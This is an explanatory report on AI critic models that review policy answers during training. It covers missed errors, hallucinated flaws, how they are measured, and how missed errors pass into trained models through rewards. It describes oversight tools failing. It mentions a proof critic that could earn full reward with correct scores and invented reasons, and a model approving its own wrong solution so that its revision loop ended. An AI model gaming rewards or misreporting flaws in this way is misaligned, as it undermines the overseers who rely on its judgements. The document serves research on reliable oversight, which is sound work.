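# Missed errors and hallucinated flaws in AI critic models used for training

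## What critics do in training and the two ways they go wrong

A critic model, or critic, is a language model that reads a task and an answer and writes a critique pointing out errors in the answer. Developers use critics to help train other language models. The model being trained, whose answers the critic reads, is called the policy. A critic can leave a real error out of its critique, called a missed error, so that the error goes uncorrected. It can also report a problem that does not exist, called a hallucinated flaw. It is hard to reduce both failures together. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but that longer critiques also contained more invented bugs.

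### One bug, four critiques

An example from the same paper shows both failures in a few lines of code. The task is to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's solution amounts to this:

```python
import os

def open_safe(path):
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise PermissionError(path)
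    return open(full)
```

The function works out the full path and then checks whether its text begins with `/safedir`. That check is the bug. The path `/safedir_private/keys.txt` begins with the same eight characters, so the function opens the file, although it lies in a different directory. The Python documentation warns of the same weakness in another function, which also compares paths one character at a time, and recommends `commonpath` instead. (A symbolic link inside `/safedir`, a shortcut to another place on the disk, would open a second hole. Assume there are none.)

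Four critiques of this function might read as follows.

| | Critique | Real bug | Other complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `/safedir_private/keys.txt` passes the check. Use `commonpath`. | Found | None |
| B | The function is correct. | Missed | None |
| C | `/safedir_private/keys.txt` passes the check, and so does `/safedir/../etc/passwd`. | Found | One invented |
| D | The function has no description, and it opens files only for reading. | Missed | Two nitpicks |

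The extra complaint in critique C is a hallucinated flaw. It sounds right because two dots in a path mean "go up one directory", and attackers do use them to escape from a folder. But `abspath` resolves the dots before the check runs, turning `A/foo/../B` into `A/B`, as the Python documentation's *os.path* page describes. The path is then `/etc/passwd`, and the function refuses it.

Critique D contains only nitpicks, complaints that are true but too minor to matter. CriticGPT, the critic that McAleese and colleagues trained, objected that the read-only mode in ChatGPT's code might create vulnerabilities. The paper presents this comment as an example of overstated severity. It also includes CriticGPT's comments on a short encryption program, which all read as if a competent reviewer wrote them, and notes that at least one describes a hallucinated bug, without saying which.

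McAleese and colleagues pose nearly the same choice as the one between critiques C and D. They asked contractors to rate each critique from 1 to 7 on separate questions: whether it caught a particular known bug, whether it left out any severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick, and whether it contained a "fake problem", the form's name for a hallucinated flaw. The contractors also gave an overall rating.

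Recall and precision summarise such judgements. Recall is the share of real errors that the critic reports. Each of the four critiques had one real bug to report, and two reported it, so recall is 50%. Precision is the share of the critic's complaints that are true. The critiques make five complaints in total, four of them true, so precision is 80%. Critique D has a precision of 100% but isn't useful because it contains only nitpicks, so nitpicks need to be counted separately.

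A third measure, the false alarm rate, is the share of correct answers in which the critic reports a flaw. For example, if the policy rewrites the function correctly with `commonpath` and the critic still reports a flaw, that is a false alarm. A low false alarm rate does not guarantee high precision. Suppose 40 of 1,000 answers contain an error, and the critic makes at most one complaint per answer. If it catches 32 of the 40 errors and raises false alarms on 5% of the 960 correct answers, which is 48, then only 32 of its 80 complaints are true, a precision of 40%.

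Sorting whole answers gives four outcomes:

| | Critic reports a flaw | Critic reports no flaw |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer contains an error** | Error caught | Missed error (verifier papers: "false positive") |
| **Answer is sound** | False alarm, from a hallucinated flaw (verifier papers: "false negative") | Sound answer passed |

The table doesn't show whether the flaws a critique names are real. Critique C belongs in the upper left cell, although half of it is invented. A critique containing only the invented complaint about dots would also go there, because the answer is wrong. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, where they rewarded a critic of mathematical proofs for predicting the scores that experts had given. On flawed proofs, the critic could earn the full reward with a correct score and made-up reasons.

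Both failures also occur outside code and mathematics. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) requires critiques of video captions to be accurate (containing no hallucinated information), complete (identifying every error) and constructive (explaining how to fix the error). A critique that hallucinates a flaw is inaccurate, and one that misses an error is incomplete.

### Why verifier papers use the names the other way round

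Much of the evidence on faulty feedback comes from research on verifiers. A verifier is any set of tests, set of rules or model that accepts or rejects an answer. A critic becomes a verifier when developers turn its critique into a score. In this research, "positive" means that the answer passed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, defines a false positive as a reward for an incorrect answer and a false negative as the rejection of a correct one. The terms have the opposite meanings when a critic is treated as a bug detector, because a detector's false positive is a report of a bug that doesn't exist.

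*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives an example of each. One problem asks for the probability that exactly four of seven islands have treasure. The policy answered 0.028672, which equals the reference answer of 448/15625, but a rule-based checker rejected it because the answer was not written as a fraction. This is a false negative for the verifier, and in a critic it would be a false alarm. Another problem asks for the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100. The policy wrote out a different sum and gave a malformed answer, but a language model acting as judge accepted it, which is a false positive for the verifier and a missed error for a critic.

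The reversal also applies to precision and recall. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that rule-based checkers of mathematical answers have a precision above 99% and an average recall of 86%. Verifier precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, so fewer than 1% of accepted answers were wrong. Verifier recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, so the checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average. In a critic, that would be a false alarm rate of 14%. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports a recall above 90% for each of two model judges used to train a coding model. This recall measures how often the judges accepted correct code, not how many bugs they caught. The smaller judge had lower precision, meaning that a larger share of the code it accepted was wrong.

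High verifier precision therefore means that few of the answers the verifier accepts contain errors. Precision depends on the policy as well as the verifier. If 99% of a policy's answers are correct, a verifier that accepts everything has a precision of 99% and misses every error. Plesner and colleagues note that each of their judges graded the output of a different policy, so the precision figures do not isolate the quality of the judge.

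From here on, recall, precision and false alarm rate describe the critic. This report uses "missed error" for what verifier papers call a "false positive".

### Three routes from the critique to the policy

Critique-based fine-tuning is any training of the policy on critiques or their results. A critique can help people label answers, serve as a reward, or guide a revised answer that becomes a training target. A faulty critique does harm by misleading the labeller, producing a wrong score, or causing a bad revision.

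CriticGPT was meant to help human labellers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, labellers compare a policy's answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the policy learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the comparisons become harder as ChatGPT's mistakes become more subtle, so the critic points out those mistakes to the labellers. They can reject its comments, but OpenAI acknowledges that hallucinated bugs sometimes led them into labelling mistakes.

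When a critic supplies the reward directly, no person comes between it and the model being trained. Shao and colleagues' proof critic summarises the issues it finds and then gives a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal flaw. That score is the reward for the model that writes the proofs. *ExecuCritic* (2026) uses a critic to train a code model and ties the critic to the results of running the code. This gives the critic a firm basis for its judgments, but it requires executable tests for every training task.

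The oldest well-known example of the revision route is *Constitutional AI* (2022). A model criticised its own response for harmful content and rewrote it, sometimes several times, and the rewritten responses were then used for supervised training. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the critique more indirectly. A small model criticises the answers of a larger one. A frozen copy of the larger model is given the critique and acts as teacher. The model being trained is not given the critique, but learns to match the teacher's word-by-word predictions. The critic does not have to solve the task or find every error, but its critique must not mislead, so the method keeps a critique only if it leads to a correct revision and passes a check for relevance.

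### Groups of answers and the advantage

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Deciding what counts as a high score is difficult because a reward of 0.5 is good on a task where most attempts fail but poor on one where most succeed.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a simple solution, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy answers the same question several times, 64 times in the original experiments, and training compares each answer with the rest of its group. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

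$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely, with a strength that grows with the size of the number.

Suppose the policy writes the file function eight times. Two versions are correct and six contain the bug, and a perfect critic leads to a reward of 1 for each correct version and 0 for the others. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct version has an advantage of 1.73 and each buggy one an advantage of −0.58. (These figures divide by eight in the standard deviation. Dividing by seven, also common, gives 1.62 and −0.54, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

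The formula uses the mean and spread of the whole group, so one wrong score changes the advantages of the other seven answers too. If all eight answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common even when the verifier is correct, and that some training methods filter them out. When the reward depends only on the finished answer, every token (a word or piece of a word) in it receives the same advantage. Training on a buggy function therefore makes its good lines less likely along with the faulty one, even if the critique located the fault precisely.

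In reinforcement learning, "critic" is also an older term for a network that estimates how much reward to expect and doesn't write critiques. GRPO replaces this network, which is typically about as large as the policy, with the group average. Calling GRPO "critic-free" means that it lacks this network, but it can still use rewards from a critic that writes critiques.

### From summaries to whole repositories

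Training language models specifically to write critiques goes back to *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), an OpenAI study. The researchers trained models to imitate human-written critiques of short summaries. Labellers who could see eight model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws than labellers who worked alone. To check that the extra flaws were real, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. Labellers with help found the planted flaw 45% of the time, against 27% without, and the share of their critiques that the summary's writer considered valid hardly changed (71% against 73%).

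This early work already showed both failures. Saunders and colleagues forced the model to produce a critique even when the summary was perfect, so it could do little but nitpick or invent flaws. They used a separate score to decide whether to ask for a critique. They also compared the model's ability to tell that an answer was flawed with its ability to name the flaw, and found no clear sign that the second was catching up with the first as models grew. A model's critique may therefore miss an error that the model has the knowledge to detect.

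CriticGPT followed in 2024. It reviewed code from real ChatGPT requests and was trained with human ratings of critiques, whereas earlier critics had relied on imitation. Contractors inserted bugs into much of the training code so that they knew what a good critique should mention. CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it read short pieces of code and could not look at other files.

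That restriction no longer applies. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI reviewer that can search all the files in a project's repository and run the code. With these abilities, a GPT-5 model caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, plausibly because it could look up how the rest of the program behaves and had less need to guess.

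Critics in 2026 take several forms. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trains small critics to guide large coding agents, which are models that complete programming tasks in many steps. The critic checks for twelve kinds of error and gives a sentence or two of advice on each one it detects, but is instructed not to propose specific code. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a system in which several agents search a proposed change for bugs in parallel, then verify their findings to remove false complaints and rank the rest by severity. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) has a separate model verify the findings. That model sees only the changed lines and none of the first agent's exploration, so that the reasoning behind a hallucinated comment does not influence it.

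## Measuring missed errors and hallucinated flaws

Developers test a critic on answers with known errors and answers known to be sound. They must first identify the sound answers with a trusted check of correctness, called an oracle. For code, the oracle is usually a set of tests. Developers then run the critic on both groups, match the flaws it reports to the known errors, and report the share of errors it missed and the share of sound answers in which it reported a flaw.

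*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) applies this procedure to hardware designs written in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The benchmark has 114 pairs of modules. Both modules in a pair are written to the same specification, but one passes its tests in simulation and the other fails. Most of the faulty modules contain real mistakes made by models that write code. The critic reads the specification and one of the two modules, then calls the module correct or buggy. Because the sound and faulty modules share the same specifications, neither set has harder tasks.

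Eleven of the twelve models that Mahmud tested missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but their false alarm rates ranged from 2% to 59%. GPT-4.1 missed 1.8% of the bugs and Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5%, so GPT-4.1 would rank higher on a test made up only of faulty modules. But GPT-4.1 also rejected 58.8% of the correct modules, while Haiku rejected 1.8%. *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (2026) reports the same problem with backtests, which are trials of trading strategies on past market data. Three of four models caught every flawed backtest, but their false alarm rates on sound ones differed by up to 79 percentage points.

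Youden's index, or J, combines the two rates by subtracting the false alarm rate from recall. A perfect critic has a J of 1. A critic that flags every answer has a recall and a false alarm rate of 100%, so its J is 0, the same as for a critic that flags nothing. On Mahmud's modules, J is 0.95 for Haiku and 0.39 for GPT-4.1.

### Why two benchmarks found opposite errors

Mahmud's reviewers mostly erred by rejecting sound work, but Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) found the reverse in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*. They had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches (proposed code changes) that coding agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. The reviewers accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong patches and rejected 6% to 20% of the correct ones, depending on the model and its effort setting.

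Much of this difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the errors. Mahmud's faulty modules fail the ordinary tests for their design. Shen and colleagues chose wrong patches that had passed one set of tests and, in nearly all cases, failed only a stricter set, so the easy errors were already gone. They also instructed the reviewer to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters, which discourages complaints. A developer who runs tests before the critic should measure the critic on errors that pass those tests, because the tests will filter out the others first.

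Prompts can also make a critic more prone to false alarms. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), five models judged programs against a specification. They often rejected correct code even with a minimal prompt, and the problem became severe with more elaborate prompts.

### Matching complaints to errors

A critic can reject a faulty answer for the wrong reason. Mahmud therefore had two models compare the explanation in each of the 1,309 correct detections with the real defect, and a person checked every explanation that the models marked as false. The real defect was named in 94% of the detections. Llama 3.3 70B did much worse. It called 74% of the faulty modules buggy, but its recall falls to 41% if it must also explain the defect correctly.

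The opposite mismatch also occurs. Across all their settings, Shen and colleagues recorded 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, and 111 of these described the defect that made the patch wrong. A person reading the critique would learn of the defect, but a reward based on the verdict would not reflect it. Developers should therefore check whether complaints match the actual defects when people will read the critiques, and whether verdicts are correct when the verdict becomes the reward.

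Matching by hand is slow when a critic produces thousands of complaints. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) automated it in two steps. A filter compares each complaint with each known bug by line numbers, wording and code, and discards pairs with nothing in common. For each remaining pair, a language model judges whether fixing the cause of one would also fix the other. The researchers tested the method on 307 findings with 67 matches that experts had confirmed. In each of five runs, the model found 65 or 66 of the matches and added at most one wrong pair.

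Broader judgements are less dependable. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) had three models judge whether the same review comments identified a known defect and whether they were useful. The judges agreed on which reviewers were better but gave different absolute scores, so scores from different judges are not comparable.

### When few answers are flawed

Precision also depends on the share of answers that are flawed, which changes as the policy improves. Suppose a critic catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of sound answers. If 100 of 1,000 answers are flawed, it catches 80 of them, misses 20, and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 sound answers. Then the policy improves, and only 20 of the next 1,000 answers are flawed.

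| | 100 of 1,000 flawed | 20 of 1,000 flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 80 | 16 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 4 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of flagged answers that are sound | 53% | 86% |
| Share of unflagged answers that are flawed | 2.4% | 0.5% |

The critic is as good as before, with a J of 0.7 in both columns, but 98 of the 114 answers it flags are now sound. Error rates drift this way during training, so a precision figure from the start of a run can be badly out of date by the end.

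Benchmarks also tend to contain more errors than ordinary work. In Shen and colleagues' sample, 55 of the 90 patches were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort rejected 32 patches, and 30 of those were wrong, a precision of 94%. By the researchers' count, only 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the ordinary tests fail stricter ones. If 16.7% of the patches under review were wrong, the same reviewer's precision would be about 66%, and its review would only modestly raise the share of accepted patches that are correct, from 83.3% to 91.2%.

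Missed errors are harder to count than false alarms, and the last row of the table shows one reason. A developer can estimate false alarms by checking the answers that the critic flagged, but missed errors are scattered among the answers it passed. Someone who re-read 100 of those passed answers would expect to find two errors in the first case and would most likely find none in the second.

### How OpenAI evaluated CriticGPT

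McAleese and colleagues evaluated CriticGPT in 2024 on two collections of code with known bugs. In the first, contractors had inserted the bugs. The second consisted of ChatGPT answers that a labeller had given a low rating, pointing out a clear problem. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to catch. The bugs in the second collection were natural, but a person had already caught each one, so the collection could not contain errors that people overlook.

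Contractors compared four critiques of the same answer side by side, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They rated each critique using the 1-to-7 questions described earlier, on coverage of the known bug, comprehensiveness, hallucinated bugs and nitpicks, and overall helpfulness. Because raters use the scale differently, McAleese and colleagues compared scores from the same rater and calculated how often each critic beat the others.

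The raters agreed more often about whether a critique caught the known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They also agreed more about which critique was better when they could refer to a description of an inserted bug. The evaluation therefore measured recall on a known bug more reliably than the critic's other complaints.

Contractors from the same pool also wrote critiques. They had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. On the natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one 63% of the time.

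The central finding, that critiques with more claims catch more bugs but also invent more, held across models too: those that hallucinated more often were also more likely to catch the real bugs. People working alone hallucinated and nitpicked far less than any model, but their critiques were the least comprehensive. CriticGPT was more comprehensive than ChatGPT and invented fewer problems, although its rate was still high. (This was CriticGPT with Force Sampling Beam Search, a search method that favours longer critiques. Without the search, it was more cautious and could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT.)

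Teams of contractors and CriticGPT did better than this tradeoff would suggest. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results were about as comprehensive as the unedited ones and contained fewer hallucinations and nitpicks. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added them, which may explain the result, since deleting comments removes invented bugs but doesn't affect how many real ones are missed unless a correct comment is deleted.

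### The re-check of "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also looked for errors that people had missed in real training data by running CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT answers that a labeller had rated "flawless". Most of the tasks did not involve code, although CriticGPT's training had focused on it. Whenever CriticGPT flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor judged that the critique had identified a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate review without critiques, a second labeller gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of the "flawless" answers.

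Both figures suggest that the first labellers had missed real errors. But the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, so it does not show that critiques make people four times as good at finding errors. If the critic flagged a quarter of the "flawless" answers, for example, 24% of those would be 6% of the whole set, no more than the second labellers found on their own. McAleese and colleagues do not report what share the critic flagged, so we cannot tell from these figures how much the critiques helped.

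The re-check also does not measure the critic's own missed errors, because nobody re-checked the answers it had passed. The other 76% includes real problems too small to change the rating much, so it does not measure hallucination. Some of the 24% may be hallucinated flaws that the contractor believed were real. A better test would have people review a mix of flagged and unflagged answers, some with critiques and some without.

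### Errors that nobody has listed

An exact recall figure requires a complete list of the real errors, which nobody has for anything longer than a short program. In *CodeReviewBench*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe how experts tried to list every issue in 50 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). Each new pass found real issues that the previous pass had missed, with no sign that the list was nearing completion. At 136 issues, the list still lacked 41 concerns that at least three tools had flagged independently. It also contained six issues that none of 20 tools caught.

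An incomplete list makes precision look too low, because a complaint about an unlisted error counts as false. Zhang and colleagues argue that it also makes recall look too high, since it leaves out errors that the critic may have missed. This is true if critics find unlisted errors less often than listed ones. The 41 missing concerns fit this condition poorly, because the researchers discovered them by looking at what the tools had found.

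The effect on precision can be large. Paina and colleagues took snapshots of 20 code repositories from the start of 2025 and listed 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They had coding agents search the snapshots for bugs. Fewer than 9% of the agents' findings matched a listed bug, so scoring against the list would count the rest as hallucinated. However, a panel of models that tried to reproduce a sample of the findings judged about 85% of the sample valid. A person who graded 180 of the findings agreed with the panel on 93% of those where both reached a verdict.

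Paina and colleagues also estimated how incomplete their list was. They projected from the pace of past fixes that maintainers would fix between 5,200 and 9,400 of the bugs in the snapshots within five to ten years. Even a critic that reported exactly those bugs would have a precision of only 26% to 47% against the list. The agents' recall was at most 21%, and it rose almost in proportion to the number of findings they reported, much as CriticGPT's did with the number of claims.

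Researchers differ in how they treat complaints that match no known error. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) plants 150 errors in 30 documents and programs and counts every other complaint as false, even one that correctly identifies an error already in the original. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) gives no precision figure because unmatched comments may be valid. Trębacz and colleagues measured their reviewer's recall on issues people had already confirmed, and acknowledge that such a test cannot judge new findings without more human input.

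Pereira and colleagues' method is more informative. They label one known defect in each pull request and measure how often the critic finds it. Separately, they have judges decide whether each of the critic's other comments is useful. The best critics found about a third of the known defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful. A developer who looked only at the comments would think well of it without knowing how much it missed.

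Reviewers can also be scored by what programmers do with their comments. *The Verification Stack* (Wang and Smith, 2026) defines a reviewer's precision as the share of its suggestions that programmers adopt, and its recall as the share of adopted suggestions that came from the reviewer. Both figures leave out errors that neither the reviewer nor a person raised. Zhang and colleagues similarly scored tools by whether programmers acted on their comments in hundreds of thousands of pull requests. Their ranking by precision broadly agreed with the ranking from the expert list (a correlation of 0.69 across 11 tools), but the rankings by recall did not reliably agree. Programmers' reactions are therefore useful for measuring bad complaints but are poor evidence about missed errors.

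### Planted and natural errors

A developer who plants errors knows what they are, but planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. For 42 of the hardware designs, Mahmud had both a real bug and a synthetic one, made by changing a single operation in the correct module. Together, the twelve models missed the real bug 28 times out of 504 and the synthetic one 9 times out of 504. Mahmud suggests that a flipped comparison is easier to notice than a model's own mistake, which sits inside code that the model wrote to look right. The false alarm rate hardly changed, because the correct modules were the same in both tests.

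The difficulty of a test set depends on how people chose its errors, whether planted or natural. In the CriticGPT study, the inserted bugs were harder for people to catch than the natural ones. The contractors had checked that an existing critic sometimes missed the bugs they inserted, while the natural bugs were ones that labellers had already caught. A test set can also omit some kinds of error. CriticGPT learned to leave out of its critiques many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, and a test on inserted bugs alone would not have revealed this.

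*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) compares five models on synthetic bugs and on real pull requests using F1, a score that is high only when precision and recall are both high. F1 was 0.847 on the synthetic bugs and 0.066 on the real pull requests. The drop may not come entirely from harder bugs, because an incomplete list of real issues would also lower the score. The two scores are too far apart to average into one figure.

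### One set of answers, many recall figures

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, shows how much recall can change while the answers stay the same. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote two solutions to each of 540 short Python problems, which each had some visible tests and a larger hidden set. Dong treated the 110 solutions that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones as defective, and 150 that passed both as correct. An auditor model, GPT-5.6 Terra, read each solution eight times, along with the specification and the visible tests. A solution counted as flagged if any reading produced a finding that the auditor graded serious enough to block it.

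A single reading caught 10.7% of the defective solutions. All eight together caught 30.0% and wrongly flagged 16.0% of the correct ones. With only 110 defective solutions, the 30.0% figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 20% to 41%. Dong then varied the model, the instructions and the rule for what counts as a flag.

| Auditor | Recall | False alarm rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, serious findings only | 30.0% | 16.0% | 0.14 |
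| GPT-5.6 Terra, any finding | 34.5% | 19.3% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, told to look for what the visible tests do not cover | 60.9% | 36.7% | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, serious findings only | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, any finding | 59.1% | 34.0% | 0.25 |
| Three models, 20 readings in total, serious findings only | 48.2% | 36.0% | 0.12 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported many problems but graded most of them as minor, so it looks almost useless when only serious findings count but better than GPT-5.6 Terra when every finding counts. The comparison is not quite fair, because Sonnet's settings made it give nearly the same verdict on every reading, so extra readings added little. Adding one sentence to GPT-5.6 Terra's instructions doubled its recall and more than doubled its false alarm rate.

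Each row of the table is an operating point, meaning a critic's combination of recall and false alarm rate. Dong concludes that a recall figure means little without the false alarm rate, the instructions and the flagging rule behind it. The wording of the task also affects both rates. In a separate test on scientific code, each program solved only one step of a research problem, but the auditor at first read a description of the whole problem. It flagged 87.7% of the defective programs and 68.7% of the correct ones, partly because it objected that a single step did not solve the whole problem. When Dong rewrote the task description to focus on the step, the auditor flagged 72.8% of the defective programs and 36.0% of the correct ones.

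### When it is unclear what counts as an error

Suppose a task asks for the most common item in a list without saying how to break ties, but the hidden tests expect the earlier of two tied items. A program that returns the later one fails the tests, so a critic that passes it is counted as missing an error, even though the program does what the task asked.

Many of the errors that critics appear to miss may come from specifications that don't settle what the hidden tests expect. In Dong's study, 57 of the 110 defective solutions were never flagged by any of the first three model families. Two models later rated these 57 and agreed that 44 had specifications that left the expected behaviour unsettled. One of the raters was the AI agent that had run the study, and no person checked the ratings. Dong also added a missing rule to 32 of the specifications, and the auditor then correctly diagnosed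 nine of the solutions, up from none. But the nine came from only five problems, too few to rule out chance.

Shen and colleagues had the same difficulty. A model examined their 55 wrong patches and judged that, for 32 of them, the original request did not require the behaviour the stricter tests checked. It found a clear requirement for only six. Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort accepted 17 of the 32 and one of the six. Six patches are too few for a reliable rate, but Opus may have missed far fewer real errors than its overall miss rate of 45% suggests. The researchers had already corrected 11 of their 90 labels after rereading the patches, changing eight from wrong to correct and three from correct to wrong.

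The answers in the sound set need the same scrutiny. In another of Dong's tests, the auditor flagged 12 of 74 scientific reports that were meant to be free of errors. Dong read all 12 complaints and found that eight correctly identified mistakes Dong had made in preparing the reports. Mahmud removed six supposedly faulty hardware modules after finding that they worked correctly and had failed their tests only because of simulation quirks. Those six had accounted for half of all the bugs that the twelve models appeared to miss.

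## How a missed error passes into the trained model

A missed error spreads when training treats an answer as good because the critic reported no flaw in it. If the critique only tells the policy what to change, an unreported error stays as common as it was. If an answer with no reported flaws earns a high rating, a full reward or a place among the examples the policy imitates, training makes the error more common. One such error is in the file function from the first section, which opens `/safedir_private/keys.txt` because that path begins with `/safedir`. Critique B passed the function as correct.

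### Ratings from human labellers

A labeller who reads the function alongside critique B has to find the bug without the critique's help. Contractors in the CriticGPT study deleted comments from critiques more often than they added them, so a labeller will often miss a bug that the critic missed and give the function a high rating.

The rating affects the policy through the reward model, which learns from comparisons between answers. Suppose the labeller compares the buggy function with a correct version that uses `commonpath`. Both look correct to the labeller, who chooses based on something else, such as length or clearer comments. If labellers choose the two versions about equally often, the reward model learns to score them about equally, and reinforcement learning doesn't discourage the bug. If labellers usually choose the buggy version because it is shorter, the reward model learns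 to score it higher, and reinforcement learning makes the bug more common.

McAleese and colleagues assumed that a policy improves when labellers catch more bugs. They did not test this, because training separate policies with and without critiques was too expensive. They also warned that critics may introduce new, consistent biases into the labels. Missed errors could cause such a bias, because labellers who all rely on one critic tend to overlook the same bugs, while labellers who work alone probably overlook different ones.

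### Revised answers as training targets

When the policy learns from revised answers, the reviser receives the function and the critique. Critique B gives it nothing to change, so it returns the function unchanged. Supervised training then raises the probability of every token in that function, including `startswith`. Critique D, which contained only nitpicks, leads to a more polished function with the same bug.

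*MMRefine* (2025), a benchmark of how well models that handle images and text refine solutions, gives an example in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet reviewed a wrong solution by GPT-4o and judged it correct. The benchmark instructs models to briefly confirm solutions they judge correct, so Claude endorsed the wrong solution.

Further rounds of revision do not help if the critic decides when to stop. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, had a model solve a problem, criticise its own solution and start again until it approved the result or reached eight attempts. In one failure, the model was asked how many pairings of a bowl and a glass are possible with four bowls and four glasses in matching colours. It counted only pairs of the same colour, answered 1 instead of 16, and then approved its own reasoning, which ended the loop. On the MATH benchmark, the loop scored 77.9%, slightly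 below the 78.8% the model scored by answering once at the same sampling temperature. Both missed errors and false alarms contributed to that result.

### A reward for the wrong answer

Suppose the policy writes eight versions of the file function, four correct and four wrong. The critic flags two of the wrong ones and misses the other two. Each flagged version gets a reward of 0 and the other six get 1, so the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

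| Answers | Advantage with a perfect critic | Advantage with two missed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 correct | +1.00 | +0.58 |
| 2 wrong and flagged | −1.00 | −1.73 |
| 2 wrong and missed | −1.00 | +0.58 |

The two answers whose errors the critic missed get the same advantage as the correct ones. The misses also distort the other six advantages, so training reinforces the correct answers too weakly and penalizes the flagged answers too strongly.

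Whether training makes a particular bug more common depends on how the critic treats it across answers. If all four wrong versions contain the `startswith` bug and the critic detects it in two of them, versions with the bug have an average advantage of −0.58, so training makes the bug rarer even though the critic missed it half the time.

Suppose the two flagged versions have no path check and the two missed versions have the `startswith` bug. Training makes the policy less likely to write versions with no check and more likely to write any of the others. If the versions with no check disappear and the others grow in proportion, correct versions rise from 50% to 67% of the policy's answers and `startswith` versions rise from 25% to 33%. A developer who watches only accuracy would see it improve and would not notice that the missed bug had become more common.

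Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a formula for the first case, in which the critic's mistakes are random. The difference between the average advantage of correct answers and that of wrong answers is

$$\frac{J}{\sigma}$$

where $J$ is Youden's index and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The critic in the example has a recall of 50% and no false alarms, so $J$ is 0.5 and the difference is 0.5/0.43, or about 1.15. A perfect critic would give 1/0.5, which is 2. Random misses therefore weaken the lesson without reversing it.

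The mathematical model behind this formula also predicts that whichever kind of correct answer is most common at the start eventually replaces the other correct kinds. A bug that the critic always passes earns the same rewards as a correct answer, so the same reasoning applies to it. If the policy writes `startswith` more often at the start than any single correct version, the bug could replace them all. The model is a simplification, since it gives each kind of answer its own adjustable probability and leaves out anything the policy learns from other tasks.

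If all eight answers contain the missed error and the critic finds nothing else wrong, every reward is 1 and every advantage is 0, so the error stays as common as before. The same happens if the critic catches the error in all eight, because every reward is then 0. The reward can remove an error only if some answers in the group avoid it. If seven answers contain the missed error and the critic flags the eighth for a different fault, the seven get an advantage of +0.38 and the eighth gets −2.65. Training then reinforces the missed error, although the group contains no correct answer.

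Groups of answers in which the critic misses every error may be fairly common. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same question, although some of this correlation may arise because the answers share the question's difficulty.

Training can also remove a missed error by accident. If the critic overlooks the `startswith` bug but rejects the function for another real fault, the whole function gets a negative advantage, so training makes the bug less likely along with the rest of the code. The next section covers training runs with deliberately faulty tests, which show how far these calculations hold in practice.

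### A copy of the model that reads the critique

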